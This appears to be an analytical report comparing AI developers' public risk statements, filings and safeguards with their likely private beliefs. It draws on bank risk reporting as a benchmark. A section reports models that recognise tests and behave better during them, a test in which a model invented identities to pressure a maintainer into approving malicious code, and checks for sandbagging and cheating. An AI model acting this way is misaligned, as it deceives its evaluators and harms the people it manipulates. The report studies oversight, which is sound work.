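In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In an amendment in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for faster research, and in a second amendment, on 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. A day earlier, in its report on the new Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report's statement was about a single model, while the amendment's was about the direction of the company's research.

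The interest rates German banks charged gave some evidence of what they privately believed, because a bank that charges too little loses its own money. A company's statement to investors is weaker evidence of what it believes. A company can be liable under American law for leaving a material risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to mention a threshold it may soon cross. Investors may also like to hear that progress is fast. Both incentives push the stated figure up, so the prospectus may be biased in the opposite direction from a safety assessment.

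The timing also makes it hard to treat the filings as Anthropic's independent view. METR published its assessment five days before the second amendment. The first amendment came before the assessment was published, but Anthropic had probably seen METR's findings by then, since it decided what to redact.

It is not clear that Anthropic was franker with investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the original filing. By this account, Anthropic also presented AI that improves its successors as its core business plan and warned that it would lose to rivals without it. Anthropic is trying to bring about the acceleration that its threshold is meant to warn of, whereas banks never aimed to have more borrowers default.

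A developer's spending might reveal more about its private beliefs than its writing does. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, against third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic is betting on very fast growth. But strong customer demand could justify the bet even if AI did nothing to speed up research. Bank interest rates were similarly ambiguous as evidence of private beliefs.

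### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

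In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The term means AI that helps to build its successors.

The October report addressed whether progress had become faster, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where recent progress had come from. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory might need 20% more research effort each year just to keep up its pace. If AI supplied all of that extra effort, it would be a major factor in every new gain, yet the index would show no speed-up. The interview also appeared weeks after the report, and the laboratory's view may have changed in between.

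The accounts differ as incentives would predict, with the cautious one in a formal report and the enthusiastic one in an interview about the company's success, but this is only one pair of statements. The explanation for Argon's score most needs checking, because under a policy like Anthropic's, progress that comes from extra computing power does not count towards the threshold. METR could reject that explanation at Anthropic because it had seen the company's data on computing power. Outsiders would need similar access to test it at Google DeepMind.

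### Safeguards and delays before proof of danger

Two decisions in 2025 contradict the banks' pattern of understating risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it applied the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models able to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had this ability, but could no longer clearly rule it out. In July, OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

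Both companies could have used the uncertainty to avoid the requirement, as a bank that understates its risk would have done. *AI and Biological Risk*, an article forecasting when models will reach such thresholds, describes their biological tests as the most thorough that developers had published, so the companies were well placed to argue that the results were inconclusive.

But caution did not require much sacrifice in these cases, because the safeguards were ready when the products were and the filters affected a narrow range of requests. The decisions are therefore little evidence of what either company would do if a high estimate meant a long delay. Anthropic also later discovered that it had left filters off for its contractors, which shows that a developer can adopt a safeguard early and still fail to apply it everywhere.

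Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more expensive measure on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. If these steps reduced one quarter's revenue by just 1%, they would cost $170 million, assuming revenue otherwise matched the last quarter's.

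A month earlier, Mowshowitz had understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless its competitors did too. The training delay is therefore better evidence than the company's written warnings that its leaders take the danger seriously. It may not add much safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay also does not show that the company's risk estimates are accurate, since leaders who take a danger seriously can still describe it in favourable terms.

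### Models that recognise a test

Even a developer that wants an accurate risk estimate may get one that is too low, because some models now recognise tests and may behave better during them. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its August assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

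Anthropic had found the same problem. According to a November article in Help Net Security, the company reported that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in this model's output than in that of its other recent models, and that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. The institute's result makes that rating less certain, though it does not suggest that the company hid anything.

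Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations but never when it suspects a test, which it does in 96% of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.08% of tests. In 1,000 tests, they would find fewer than one instance on average, compared with 20 if the model behaved as it does in real situations, and they would have a 45% chance of finding none.

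That is close to the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and misbehave anyway. Tests still catch serious misconduct. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of harm outside the test.

An AI model may behave better when it is being tested. Banks do not have this problem when they estimate defaults, because borrowers do not repay more often when someone checks the estimate. Agreement between a developer and an outside tester is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the same behavior can mislead both if they use similar tests.

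When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning (*Progress Report*, 2025). The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. But METR's confidence in the results came partly from OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so the outside check depended to some extent on the developer's honesty.

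### Who lets the evaluators in

Most of these cases concern Anthropic, largely because it publishes long assessments and has let outsiders examine them. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. Four of the five took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies with little to hide are probably more willing to let in an outside evaluator, so the gap between reported and private estimates may be larger at companies that haven't let one in. A simple count of known faults would make Anthropic look the worst because it has disclosed the most.

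Outside checks also depend on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report as a source. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic gave METR far more access for the November study, but partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

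METR took no payment for that study, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, whereas the European Central Bank's inspectors do not need a bank's goodwill to inspect it again.

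Finally, no catastrophe has occurred that could show whose estimate was right. METR's figure of about two is also an estimate, so comparing it with Anthropic's is more like comparing two banks' ratings of the same borrower than counting defaults. Something closer to a backtest is possible for the pace of research, because Anthropic showed METR forecasts of a future model's performance, which can later be checked against the model's actual results. But Anthropic redacted the details of those forecasts, so outsiders cannot check them.
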